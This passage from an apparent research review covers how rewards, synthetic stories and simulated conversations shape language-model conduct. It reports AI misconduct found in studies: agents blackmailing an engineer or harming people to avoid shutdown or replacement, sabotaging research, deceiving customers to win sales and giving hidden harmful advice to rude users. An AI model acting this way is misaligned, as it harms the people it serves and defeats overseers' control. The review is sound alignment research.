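The training made the messages more persuasive. In a test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices. It is less clear whether deception caused this improvement. With the simpler method, the number of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, but its win rate against the untrained model improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The added misrepresentation therefore seems to have brought almost no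 benefit.

Unlike preference labels, the customers' written thoughts give reasons. But on average, El and Zou found about as much misconduct with the thoughts as without them. The reasons didn't reduce misconduct because customers saw only the pitch, so they could explain why it was appealing but couldn't object that it was false.

*AI-LieDar* (2024) tested models in 2,160 simulated conversations across 60 scenarios where reaching the goal conflicted with telling the truth. Removing the motive for lying from the instructions raised the rate of truthful behaviour by about 40%. Telling models to be truthful reduced lying, especially in stronger models, but did not eliminate it. Honesty affected success most when the goal was easy to count, such as selling something. Developers who want a clean training signal will tend to choose such goals, where lying has the most effect on the score.

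Part of the answer from research on SOTOPIA is that good conduct often helps an agent succeed. On the hard tasks, human raters scored Wang and colleagues' trained model 1.11 points higher than the base model for social rules and 1.91 points higher for relationship, although neither dimension had influenced the training data. Yu and colleagues found that rewarding only the relationship produced a goal score of 7.24, about the same as the 7.21 from rewarding only the goal. An agent whose goal is to get a favour is more likely to succeed if it is pleasant. But in the cases that matter for alignment, good conduct conflicts with success, and rewarding the agent for reaching its goal then favours lying. El and Zou propose stronger governance and better incentives, which would leave the training method unchanged.

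### Moral rules as rewards in a game

The other approach is to reward the action itself. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with two billion parameters, on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The cells show the model's points first and the opponent's second:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
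|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Model defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, defecting earns one point more whatever the opponent does. Over repeated rounds, defecting can earn less in total because the opponent can retaliate. In most of the reported experiments, the opponent was another learning model or a fixed strategy called tit-for-tat, which copies the player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, two rounds of mutual cooperation earn the player 6 points, while two rounds of defection earn 4 + 1 = 5.

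The researchers trained the model with four different rewards. The selfish reward is the model's own points. The duty-based reward deducts 3 points when the model breaks the norm against defecting on a player who has just cooperated, and is otherwise zero. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. The combined reward adds the duty-based penalty to the selfish reward.

The table shows what the model earns if the opponent repeats its move from the last round. The upper half covers cooperation and the lower half covers defection.

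| Situation | Model's move | Selfish | Duty-based | Utilitarian | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent cooperates twice | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 |
| Opponent cooperates twice | Defect | 4 | −3 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Opponent defects twice | Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 |
| Opponent defects twice | Defect | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

With a cooperative opponent, every reward except the selfish one is higher for cooperating. Against an opponent who defects, the duty-based reward is the same whether the model cooperates or defects, because the norm protects only cooperators. The utilitarian reward is higher for cooperating, even though the opponent takes all the points, because 4 points for the opponent are worth more than 1 for each player. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which tests models in games where ethics and payoffs conflict, cites evidence that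 moral constraints can leave a model open to exploitation in this way. The combined reward avoids the problem because it is higher for defecting in return. Its penalty must be more than 1 point, because defecting gains a player 1 point in a round.

Tennant and colleagues report that the models learned the moral strategies. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could also unlearn this when the researchers switched to a moral reward halfway through training. The researchers prompted the model throughout to choose the move that would earn it the most points, so it learned to cooperate against the literal wording of its instructions. An agent has to do something similar to stay honest when a lie would help achieve a user's goal.

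A written reward rule is the most direct answer to the problem of the persuasive liar. Under the duty-based reward, an agent loses 3 points for a betrayal, however much it gains by betraying, and anyone can read the rule and dispute it. A reward model learned from preference labels contains no such rule to read. But somebody has to write the rule and define the situations in which it applies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can check for a betrayal by looking at two moves. In Jonas's conversation with the manager, it would have to determine what Jonas knows, what he implied and what the manager now believes, and a developer would probably have to hand that decision back to a model judge.

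*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses SFT instead of trial and error. The researchers took one selfish and one moral utility function from behavioural economics, calculated the best choice under each in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, and trained GPT-4o on those choices. Their method also depends on a formula for what is right, so it faces the same difficulty outside games.

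### From one game to other situations

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the moral strategies their models had learned in one game carried over to four other games with two players and two moves, and some did. But the models failed when the researchers swapped the tokens that stood for the two actions. They had apparently learned, in part, to favour particular symbols rather than to avoid betraying a cooperator.

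Wording affects play even more when the moves have their usual names. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma nearly every time, whatever the payoffs, when the options were called Cooperate and Defect. When the researchers renamed the options Circle and Square, all four models switched to an erratic mixture of moves. A high cooperation rate in a game with the familiar labels therefore shows very little about a model's values. Tennant and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem and called the moves action1 and action2 in training.

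*MoralReason* (2025) argues that Tennant and colleagues' test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model learned anything general, and that rewarding only the final choice leaves the model's reasoning unexamined. Its method applies reinforcement learning to the moral reasoning as well as the decision.

*Pedagogical Games*, a paper listed for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses the first objection. It fine-tuned a model with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games with no moral language, then tested it in interactive environments whose content was unrelated to the games. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but the largest reduction occurred only when the training used iterated public goods games and the complexity of the environment matched the model's capability. Pairwise games of reciprocity did not produce the effect.

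In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Suppose four players have 10 points each and the pot doubles. A player who puts in 10 points gets back only 5 of them, so each player always does better individually by keeping the points. But if all four put in all their points, each ends up with 20.

The failure of the pairwise games matters for the earlier work because the iterated prisoner's dilemma is a pairwise game. A model can play it well by reacting to one opponent's last move, a habit with no obvious use elsewhere. A free rider in a public goods game takes a little from each of several players, and learning not to do this may be closer to learning not to harm people in general. This explanation is speculative, and the finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. But the difference between the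 two kinds of game would be hard to explain if the models had simply become more agreeable.

Some choices of games can also make agents do worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), agents went through a curriculum of progressively more complex games, and their payoffs in a public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. A much simpler change helped in another game, the stag hunt, where players do best if they all cooperate but risk losing out if the others don't. Letting four agents send each other a single word before playing raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%.

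Players who communicate in words can also deceive each other. In the numerical games Tennant and colleagues used, a player can betray an opponent but can't lie to one. If players could exchange promises before they moved, a program could compare each promise with the move that followed, and the reward could penalise lies without needing a model to judge whether a player had lied.

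## Training on stories as documents

A model trained on stories learns to predict the next words, as it did in pretraining, without a reward rule, score or label. This training can still change how an assistant behaves in conversations that have nothing to do with fiction.

### How a story can change an assistant

A model predicts a speaker's words more accurately if it can infer what kind of person is speaking. Suppose many stories feature patient, well-informed people who advise their friends and usually refuse to lie for anyone. A model trained on these stories learns to associate such people with refusing to lie. When a user later asks a patient, well-informed chatbot to write Maya's hospital story, the chatbot resembles those advisers, so a refusal becomes more likely even though the format is new.

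*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) uses "persona" to mean the traits, values and style that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. The paper builds on the persona selection model, a hypothesis from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) that a model learns to imitate a huge range of people and characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, the assistant inherits traits from the characters in its training text, and a developer could improve it by adding better characters.

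A result in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) fits this account. The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a staged scenario where an AI agent could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, although it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. The researchers think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what AIs usually do in fiction, and that a different name takes it further from the character that Anthropic's safety training shaped.

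### Short documents about well-behaved AI

The documents that cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% in Tice and colleagues' experiment averaged about 740 tokens, or roughly 550 words, which is much shorter than most stories. Language models wrote thousands of them for each of 2,671 test questions. The researchers mixed them into 500 billion tokens of web text, and then into the higher-quality text used in midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining.

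They also trained models on web text with most discussion of AI removed, and on documents about AIs that behave badly. All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on questions with matching documents. For the last column, they prompted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

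| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Aligned AI, throughout training | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned AI, only in a short final stage | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout training | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI, only in a short final stage | 74% | 46% | 43% |

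The good examples still had an advantage after post-training, but a smaller one. Without the prompt, the rate rose from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data, which dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, while their own documents dealt with deception and power-seeking by the AI.

Adding examples of good AI behavior also helped far more than removing text about AI. A model that has read almost nothing about AI has little basis for predicting what a well-behaved one would do. The researchers' documents often describe an AI considering the misaligned action before rejecting it.

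The good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Their effect on character seems narrow, because the base models' scores on the Big Five personality traits hardly changed.

The short final stage used only 500 million tokens of synthetic documents and an equal amount of ordinary text, but after post-training its effect was nearly as large as that of including the documents throughout training. A developer can apply a final stage to an existing model and avoid training one from scratch, which took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $35,000 for each of these small models.

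Minder and colleagues, however, found that a different kind of text had to be introduced early to improve moral choices. They inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents. In each reflection, the future assistant comments on the preceding text in light of a written constitution. Three-billion-parameter models trained on these reflections from the start made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Models trained on them only in midtraining did not, although they became harder to jailbreak.

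Tice and colleagues' documents describe AIs in situations much like the test questions, and a model may be able to learn late in training how AIs are expected to act in those situations. Comments on ordinary web pages have to change a model's priorities more generally, which may take longer. No one has tested this explanation by adding both kinds of text to the same model at the same stages.

### Long stories that did much worse

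Tice and colleagues also tried longer fiction, which made up 1–2% of midtraining. One collection contained 5,219 public-domain stories rewritten to include a good AI. In one of them, Huckleberry Finn gains a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The collection totaled 881 million tokens, or about 169,000 per story, the length of a full novel.

The other collection contained 28,872 stories averaging about 12,000 tokens. The stories varied in place, period and conflict. They featured a virtuous being who behaved according to a list of principles and whose name was a token the model had never seen. For the test, the researchers told the model that it was this being.

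Both collections did far worse than the short documents. When the model answered as the newly named being, though, it chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues take this as some evidence that training can give good habits to a persona other than the AI assistant. But they had removed most other text about AI from these models' training data. That alone lowers the rate from 45% to 31%, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

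Tice and colleagues offer three possible explanations. They think the short documents' resemblance to the test may account for most of the difference. Information density may also matter, since nearly every sentence in a short report on an AI's decision concerns that decision, while most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people. In these stories, the good AI often wasn't even the main character. Finally, a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes choices.

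Fiction itself is probably not the problem, because the successful collection included science-fiction passages and film plot summaries. Its fiction was short and dealt directly with the kind of choice in the test.

### Anthropic's stories about an admirable AI

Kutasov and colleagues had better results with fiction. They wanted to reduce misconduct in honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that offer a model an unethical way to reach its goal. In the best-known scenario, an AI agent learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down, and that he is having an affair. It can blackmail him to prevent the shutdown.

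In the first story experiment, researchers asked a pretrained model to write fiction about an AI that acts in accordance with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The stories, 14 million tokens in total, were clearly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. The researchers trained a base model on them, then on ordinary chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less often in the honeypots than a model that had received only the chat training.

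The next set had about 12,000 stories and 30 million tokens. Many were about ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The narration described what the AI thought, felt and did as it set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm when a conversation became hard. Kutasov and colleagues chose these themes because a model learns about character mostly from text about people. They reasoned that an assistant with the habits of a psychologically healthy person might also behave like one in unfamiliar situations.

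Adding this set of stories to the existing documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure. If the documents alone had left a rate of 30%, the stories would have lowered it to between 10% and 23%. In the largest reported improvement, a big collection of constitution documents and positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That reduction is the combined effect of both, so it can't be attributed to the stories alone.

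Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of the stories mattered. The focus on psychological health may have been important, or any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked. They found that models with better recall of the constitution also blackmailed less often, which they take as a sign that the models had absorbed its content to some extent. But larger document collections could have improved both scores, so the correlation is weak evidence that absorbing the constitution reduced blackmail.

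The assistant also hadn't fully taken on the character in the documents. The model answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what it believes itself. Minder and colleagues call the missing step persona binding, in which post-training attaches the assistant to the persona from pretraining. In their experiments, the benefits shrank when the post-training conversations did not match that persona.

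The developer made all the measurements that Kutasov and colleagues report, using its own models and training data. The researchers acknowledge that other organisations might get different results with different base models.

### Traits that pass from human characters

An assistant can also take on the habits of human characters. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model Kimi-K2.6 on short synthetic stories about people, most of which include no AI. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes one.

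In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice on everyday matters, such as planning a trip. In 100 of them, the person asking suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper keeps the same friendly tone but responds with subtly harmful advice. In the other 5,900, both stay polite and the advice is good.

Another model then played a user who asked the assistant for advice in 12 new situations. In one conversation with a model that had learned the pattern, the user's kitchen circuit breaker keeps tripping. The assistant gives safe advice until the user becomes rude, then recommends bypassing the breaker.

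| Training data | Harmful advice to polite users | Harmful advice to rude users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 harmless stories | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 harmless stories and 100 sabotage stories | 0% | 16% |

A developer who tested the model only with polite users would have found nothing wrong. The assistant could not have just copied phrases from the stories, because the test covered different topics and the harmful advice took a different form each time.

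In another experiment, the stories conveyed a preference through body language alone. A helper's fingers might pause over the keyboard when someone mentions a spreadsheet, but her advice is still correct and she never complains. Two model judges screened out any story whose narration stated the preference openly. Kimi-K2.6 then had to choose between spreadsheet tasks and emotional support tasks, presented in pairs with one of each.

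| Stories used for training | Chose the spreadsheet task | Chose logic over comforting books or films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| No preference | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The last column shows a shift on tasks that did not appear in the stories, such as hard puzzles, so the model had learned something broader than an attitude to spreadsheets. The shift was smaller for the helpers who disliked spreadsheets.

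The researchers also tested which characters' habits the assistant adopts. They gave two types of character different responses to the same trigger. For instance, when someone said "don't", a helpful character started talking about bees and a dismissive one about crows. After training on equal numbers of stories about each, the assistant reproduced the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the other character was instead a polite person who asked for help, the rates were closer, at about 30% for the helpful character's habit and 20% for the polite character's.

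The pattern reversed when a system prompt made the assistant dismissive. The model had learned both habits, and the character it was playing determined which one appeared. *Story Imprinting* calls this the affinity effect.

Even an incidental detail could change how much a character influenced the assistant. In one set of stories, otherwise identical helpers owned mugs or sweatshirts from different universities. The assistant adopted habits from helpers linked to elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% from the other helpers.

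The same detail affected moral opinions. After training on stories that debated whether to put future generations or people alive today first, the assistant favoured future generations in 54.8% of its answers when elite characters had defended that view, and in 21.1% when they had defended the opposite view. When the stories assigned universities to characters at random, the figure was 27.5%. But when the models had to choose between two charities, training on even these randomised stories raised the share of future-focused choices from 16.3% to 69.2%. Training on the debates can therefore shift a model's values even when the characters' universities are unrelated to their views.

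These results complicate the persona selection model. The stories are in the third person and provide no direct evidence of what the assistant is like, and talking about bees when someone says "don't" is not part of any familiar character. *Story Imprinting* suggests a simpler mechanism, in which the language model represents a helpful person in a story and a helpful assistant in a chat in similar ways, so a habit learned for one also appears in the other.

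### When stories do harm

The sabotage experiment suggests that developers should worry most about bad behaviour in likeable characters. A courteous expert who quietly misleads people who are rude to him resembles the assistant much more closely than an obvious villain does. If the affinity effect holds in full-scale training, filtering out stories about evil robots would miss some of the most influential bad examples.

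*Story Imprinting* also cites research by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which pretraining documents most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a human struggling to survive in the desert.

Training on collections of moral tales as plain text could also teach a model the behaviour they condemn, along with the condemnation. In Moral Stories, the same person has the same reasonable goal in both the moral and immoral branches, so they can be just as pleasant and competent when they break the norm as when they keep it. Nobody appears to have tested this risk with Moral Stories, but a cautious developer could train on only the moral branches, or clearly mark the immoral ones as examples to avoid.

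Tice and colleagues found that timing also affects the harm. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised the misalignment rate only slightly when they appeared throughout training, and after post-training that model did better than one trained on ordinary text. When the documents appeared only in a short stage at the end, the rate rose to 74% and remained above the ordinary model's after post-training. Early exposure may help a model recognise bad behaviour, which could make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. Developers would be unwise to rely on this result, because the researchers tested only one size of model.

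### Explaining the reasons before fine-tuning

A related method uses documents to influence what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations that showed the intended behaviour.

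In their simplest example, Li and colleagues first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining why an assistant prefers certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant has these preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations were consistent with both values, so the documents determined which one each model learned.

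Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about how an AI should respond to the prospect of being replaced, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They tested two open Qwen models in scenarios where an email agent could harm people to avoid being replaced.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
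| Spec documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this result. The advantage of the documents also depended on how much fine-tuning followed. With up to 80,000 example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents.

The researchers also compared a spec that only listed rules with one that explained the values behind them. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with a longer list of detailed rules, and 2% with explanations. The comparison supports including reasons in stories too, although the texts were about rules and had no plot.

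### How easily later training undoes the effect

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether such documents still work when the later training data contains mistakes. They invented a world in which a model chooses ships for trading runs. Documents described dispatchers who either followed a charter of rules or chose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice.

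At first, the results agreed with Li and colleagues'. When the approaches conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters that had been trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time. But replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%, despite the 190 million tokens of training about the charter. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

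The documents also helped less than expected with rules that fine-tuning did not cover. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Training on the documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers following the two clauses with general descriptions of such conduct. This suggests that stories showing a norm in action work better than documents that only praise it.

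Evidence is mixed on whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, which improved the model further. In one of Baines and colleagues' tests without written reasoning, the documents' effect fell from 34% after supervised fine-tuning to 8% after reinforcement learning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheapest crew.

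The rewards may account for the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. In the shipping task, a model could ignore the charter and still earn the reward. Baines and colleagues' world is artificial, and they caution that their methods may not match those of large AI companies. But commercial training also rewards models for finishing tasks, which sometimes favours dishonest shortcuts.

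Ordinary fine-tuning can remove a newly learned value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents meant to encourage compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect that Tice and colleagues found persisted after training on millions of conversations, but their models were trained on far more synthetic text. Even the models that were given the synthetic documents only in a short final stage were trained on 500 million tokens of them, compared with about 5 million in the animal experiment.

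### Why the results on fiction differ

The experiments on stories differ in too many ways for any single comparison to show why Anthropic's fiction worked and Tice and colleagues' longer fiction did not. The table lists the main differences, with lengths given as averages.

| Text | Length in tokens | Character with the relevant behaviour | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short documents about AI decisions | 740 | An AI facing a high-stakes choice | Two written options, in similar situations |
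| Rewritten novels | 169,000 | An AI companion, often in a minor role | The same written options |
| Stories about a newly named being | 12,000 | That being, often in a minor role | The same options, answered as that being |
| Anthropic's stories with narrated thoughts | 2,500 | An AI, often talking to users | An agent with a chance to misbehave |
| Stories about helpers with odd habits | 700 | A human adviser | Conversation with a user |

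The shorter texts had clearer effects, which fits the idea that density matters. But a shortage of relevant text can't explain why the rewritten novels failed. If only 2% of their 881 million tokens described the AI's behaviour, that would still be about 18 million tokens, more than Anthropic's entire first story collection. The way the text is spread out may matter more. The relevant passages in the novels were far apart, and the novels made up a small part of midtraining. *Story Imprinting* found that some habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chats, but transfer from rival characters to a base model became much weaker in a mixture resembling pretraining data. Yet Tice and colleagues' short documents worked even though they made up only about 1% of the training text.

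A story can change a model's preferences without giving reasons, as the spreadsheet stories did. Reasons may still help a model apply a norm in new situations, as Li and colleagues' comparison of rules and explanations suggests. Anthropic's results don't settle whether they do, and nobody has yet published a comparison of the same stories with and without the character's thoughts.

The likeness between character and assistant probably explains part of the difference. Huckleberry Finn's AI companion is good company on an adventure but spends little time doing an assistant's work. Many of Anthropic's stories show an AI handling a difficult user, which is close to what an assistant does. The likeness that matters seems to be in role and manner, since AI characters did not influence the assistant significantly more than human ones in preliminary experiments for *Story Imprinting*. But likeness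 can't explain the whole difference, because the researchers told the model in the test that it was the newly named being, and its results still fell well short of those from the short documents.

Model size is another plausible factor. Anthropic and the *Story Imprinting* researchers used much more capable models than Tice and colleagues did, and Baines and colleagues' largest model learned more about the clauses missing from its fine-tuning than a smaller one did. But the 6.9-billion-parameter model did apply the short documents' lessons to questions with no matching documents, so if size was the obstacle, it specifically hindered learning from indirect examples.

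Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the stories were compared with. Tice and colleagues compared theirs with documents written for the situations in the test. Adding those documents in midtraining to a model with most other text about AI removed cut the misaligned rate from 31% to 2%. The best result Anthropic reports from adding its 12,000 stories is a threefold reduction, which would have left that rate at about 10% and still looked poor in comparison. Kutasov and colleagues compared their stories with training that lacked them, which is a much easier standard to beat. This difference doesn't overturn the negative result that Tice and colleagues report for the rewritten novels, but stories of similar value could be described as either "much worse than the short documents" or "a useful improvement", depending on the comparison.

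The evidence so far gives little reason to avoid fiction, but good reason to keep stories short, centre them on a character who does the assistant's kind of work, and show that character following the norm. To test this fairly, researchers could write up the same AI decisions as reports and as stories of several lengths, with and without the character's thoughts. They could then train copies of the same model on equal amounts of each version and test them as agents in situations that none of the texts describe. Tice and colleagues propose a smaller version of this test, in which stories about the newly named being would use the same scenarios as their short documents.

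## What training on conversations fails to teach

Developers who train a model on stories or documents usually train it on conversations afterwards, and conversation data has its own weaknesses. A simulated speaker may know things a real one couldn't. The conversations may not resemble the work the model will do, such as sending emails or editing files. Answers may be correct but not explain why. In the available experiments, missing explanations seem to be the most harmful of these weaknesses, but developers can include explanations in the conversations.

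### When one model writes both sides

The easiest way to simulate a conversation is to have one model write all of it. That model has access to both speakers' goals and secrets, which no participant in a real conversation has. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this difference in *Is this the real life?*.

The researchers ran SOTOPIA's scenarios, in which each character has a private goal, in three modes. In script mode, one model read both characters' profiles and goals and wrote the whole conversation at once. In agent mode, two models took turns, each knowing only its own character's goal and secrets. Mind-reader mode was the same, except that each model could also see the other character's goal and secrets. The researchers ran 450 conversations per mode with GPT-3.5 and again with Mixtral-8x7B, and GPT-4 rated how well the characters reached their goals.

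Goal scores were significantly higher in script and mind-reader mode than in agent mode. In a cooperative task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and try to find one they share. Mind readers did about as well as scripted characters, so hidden information was the main obstacle. In a bargaining task, mind readers did significantly worse than scripted characters, even though they could see the other side's goal. Scripted buyers and sellers nearly always reached a deal, while the separate agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely.

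People also found the scripts more natural. The separate agents made long, repetitive speeches, and telling them to be brief didn't easily fix this.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations from new scenarios, then had it play single characters in agent mode. People then judged its conversations to be as natural as the scripts. Its goal scores rose but stayed significantly below those of the scripts, and they hardly changed when the task was to find a mutual friend.

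A shortcut in the scripts explains this. On average, the mutual friend's name first came up 13% of the way through a script, compared with 39% in agent mode. A scripted character asks about the right person almost at once because the writer has read both lists. The fine-tuned model copied the guessing without having that information. In one conversation, it asked whether the stranger knew Chris, mentioned that Chris loved mountain biking, and moved on to Demetrius when that failed. In the same scenario, the model without fine-tuning listed five names, including the mutual friend's.

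Bargaining scores improved more, but Zhou and colleagues think the model probably learned an agreeable style rather than how to negotiate. Scripted conversations ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% in agent mode. After fine-tuning, the agent-mode figure was 93%. When the buyer's target price is below the seller's, a sale means at least one of them missed their target. A model trained on conversations that usually end in agreement might also give in when a user keeps repeating a harmful request, although the experiment did not test this.

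Research papers often don't state how much their simulated speakers know. Zhou and colleagues had to search the code of *Generative Agents*, a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town, to find out how it had produced its conversations. In the initial version, one model wrote both sides of each conversation. Zhou and colleagues also count MATRIX among the all-knowing simulations, although its moderator limits which characters notice an action. They propose that researchers publish a "simulation card" with such details.

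GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are old models, and current agents are probably better at working out what a stranger knows. But using a stronger model to write the scripts would not fix them, because it would still have access to both lists of friends.

### Whether simulated people are becoming more lifelike

Separate agents with private information can still behave unlike people, and developers might hope that larger models will solve this without special effort. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) compared 85 models with the same architecture and source of training text. The models predicted answers to a worldwide survey of values, choices in psychology experiments, and the later answers of Americans in a study that began in 1986. More computing power steadily reduced the error on all three tasks and explained at least 85% of the variation between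 models.

But the improvement was uneven. Ziems and colleagues expect scale alone to do little to improve results on at least a third of the psychology experiments. Larger models were no better at matching people's aversion to risk, or the shortcuts people use when they apply what they learned in one task to a related one. Even after the researchers fine-tuned models on the experiments, the largest, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did not do significantly better than the smallest on four of the five tasks that had improved least with scale. Models also improved more slowly at matching the opinions of populations that English web text rarely covers.

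All of these tasks were multiple-choice, so they don't show whether simulated conversations are becoming more realistic. Ziems and colleagues also used only base models, partly because post-training narrows the range of a model's answers. Developers often generate conversations with chat models, so they may lose part of the improvement.

The training objective can also make a simulated person less lifelike. Suppose that someone in Jonas's position would lie for Maya six times out of ten. If the dataset records only one choice, SFT pushes the model towards making that choice every time. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) points out that accuracy can't detect this problem. A model that always lies gets the same accuracy score as one that lies 60% of the time, because both have the same most likely answer, even though the first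 model's rate of lying is 40 percentage points too high.

Wang and colleagues measured the full range of answers by giving 193 people 100 survey questions. For each question, people divided a set of balls among the options to show how likely they were to choose each one. The training data included only the option that got the most balls. Their method, SALT, trains a model on the mix of answers that similar people gave to the same question. It draws on a wider group of people when the model's predictions are more spread out.

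The researchers measured error as KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match people's. Qwen3-8B scored 4.28 before training, 1.29 after SFT and 0.29 after SALT. DPO increased the error to 6.88. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their preference pairs, which treated every option a person didn't pick as a bad answer, even one they might have picked on another day. SALT helped most on questions where people's answers varied widely. Where people had one clear answer, it beat SFT on only some measures.

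Even a perfect simulation of Jonas would lie to the manager in 60% of conversations. It could help a developer predict people's behaviour, but it would be a bad example for the assistant to imitate.

*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (Gao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conversation. Its agents live in a simulated town and take part in social events. The host knows nearly everything about an event and the other agents know only parts of it, so they have to talk to each other. At each step, GPT-4o proposed three options for what an agent might plan, say, do or treat as important. A person then picked the best one or wrote a better one.

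The annotators had to judge each option by what the agent knew at the time. This rule should keep most lucky guesses out of the data. It can't work perfectly, because each annotator controlled two or three agents and couldn't forget what the others had seen.

The 57,239 preference pairs also show that a model's choices can differ greatly from people's. GPT-4o ranked the same three options as the annotators, and for dialogue its top-ranked option matched the annotator's choice only 35% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Letting the model choose its own training conversations would therefore have produced quite different data.

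After training on the annotators' choices, agents based on Qwen2.5-14B spent 36% of their time coordinating the event, up from 8%. The KL divergence between how they spent their time and how people did fell from 0.610 to 0.084. Most of the improvement in the agents' quality ratings came from SFT on the accepted options, and DPO added little. But the people in this comparison were annotators steering agents through the same interface, and model judges supplied the quality ratings. Eight software engineers produced the whole dataset, and only one judged each step, so Gao and colleagues could not measure how often people would disagree.

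### Safety training without tools

A model may refuse to write the hospital story for Jonas. But nobody asks an email agent to lie when its goal is to get Maya's shift excused, so it has to notice on its own that the message it is about to send is a lie.

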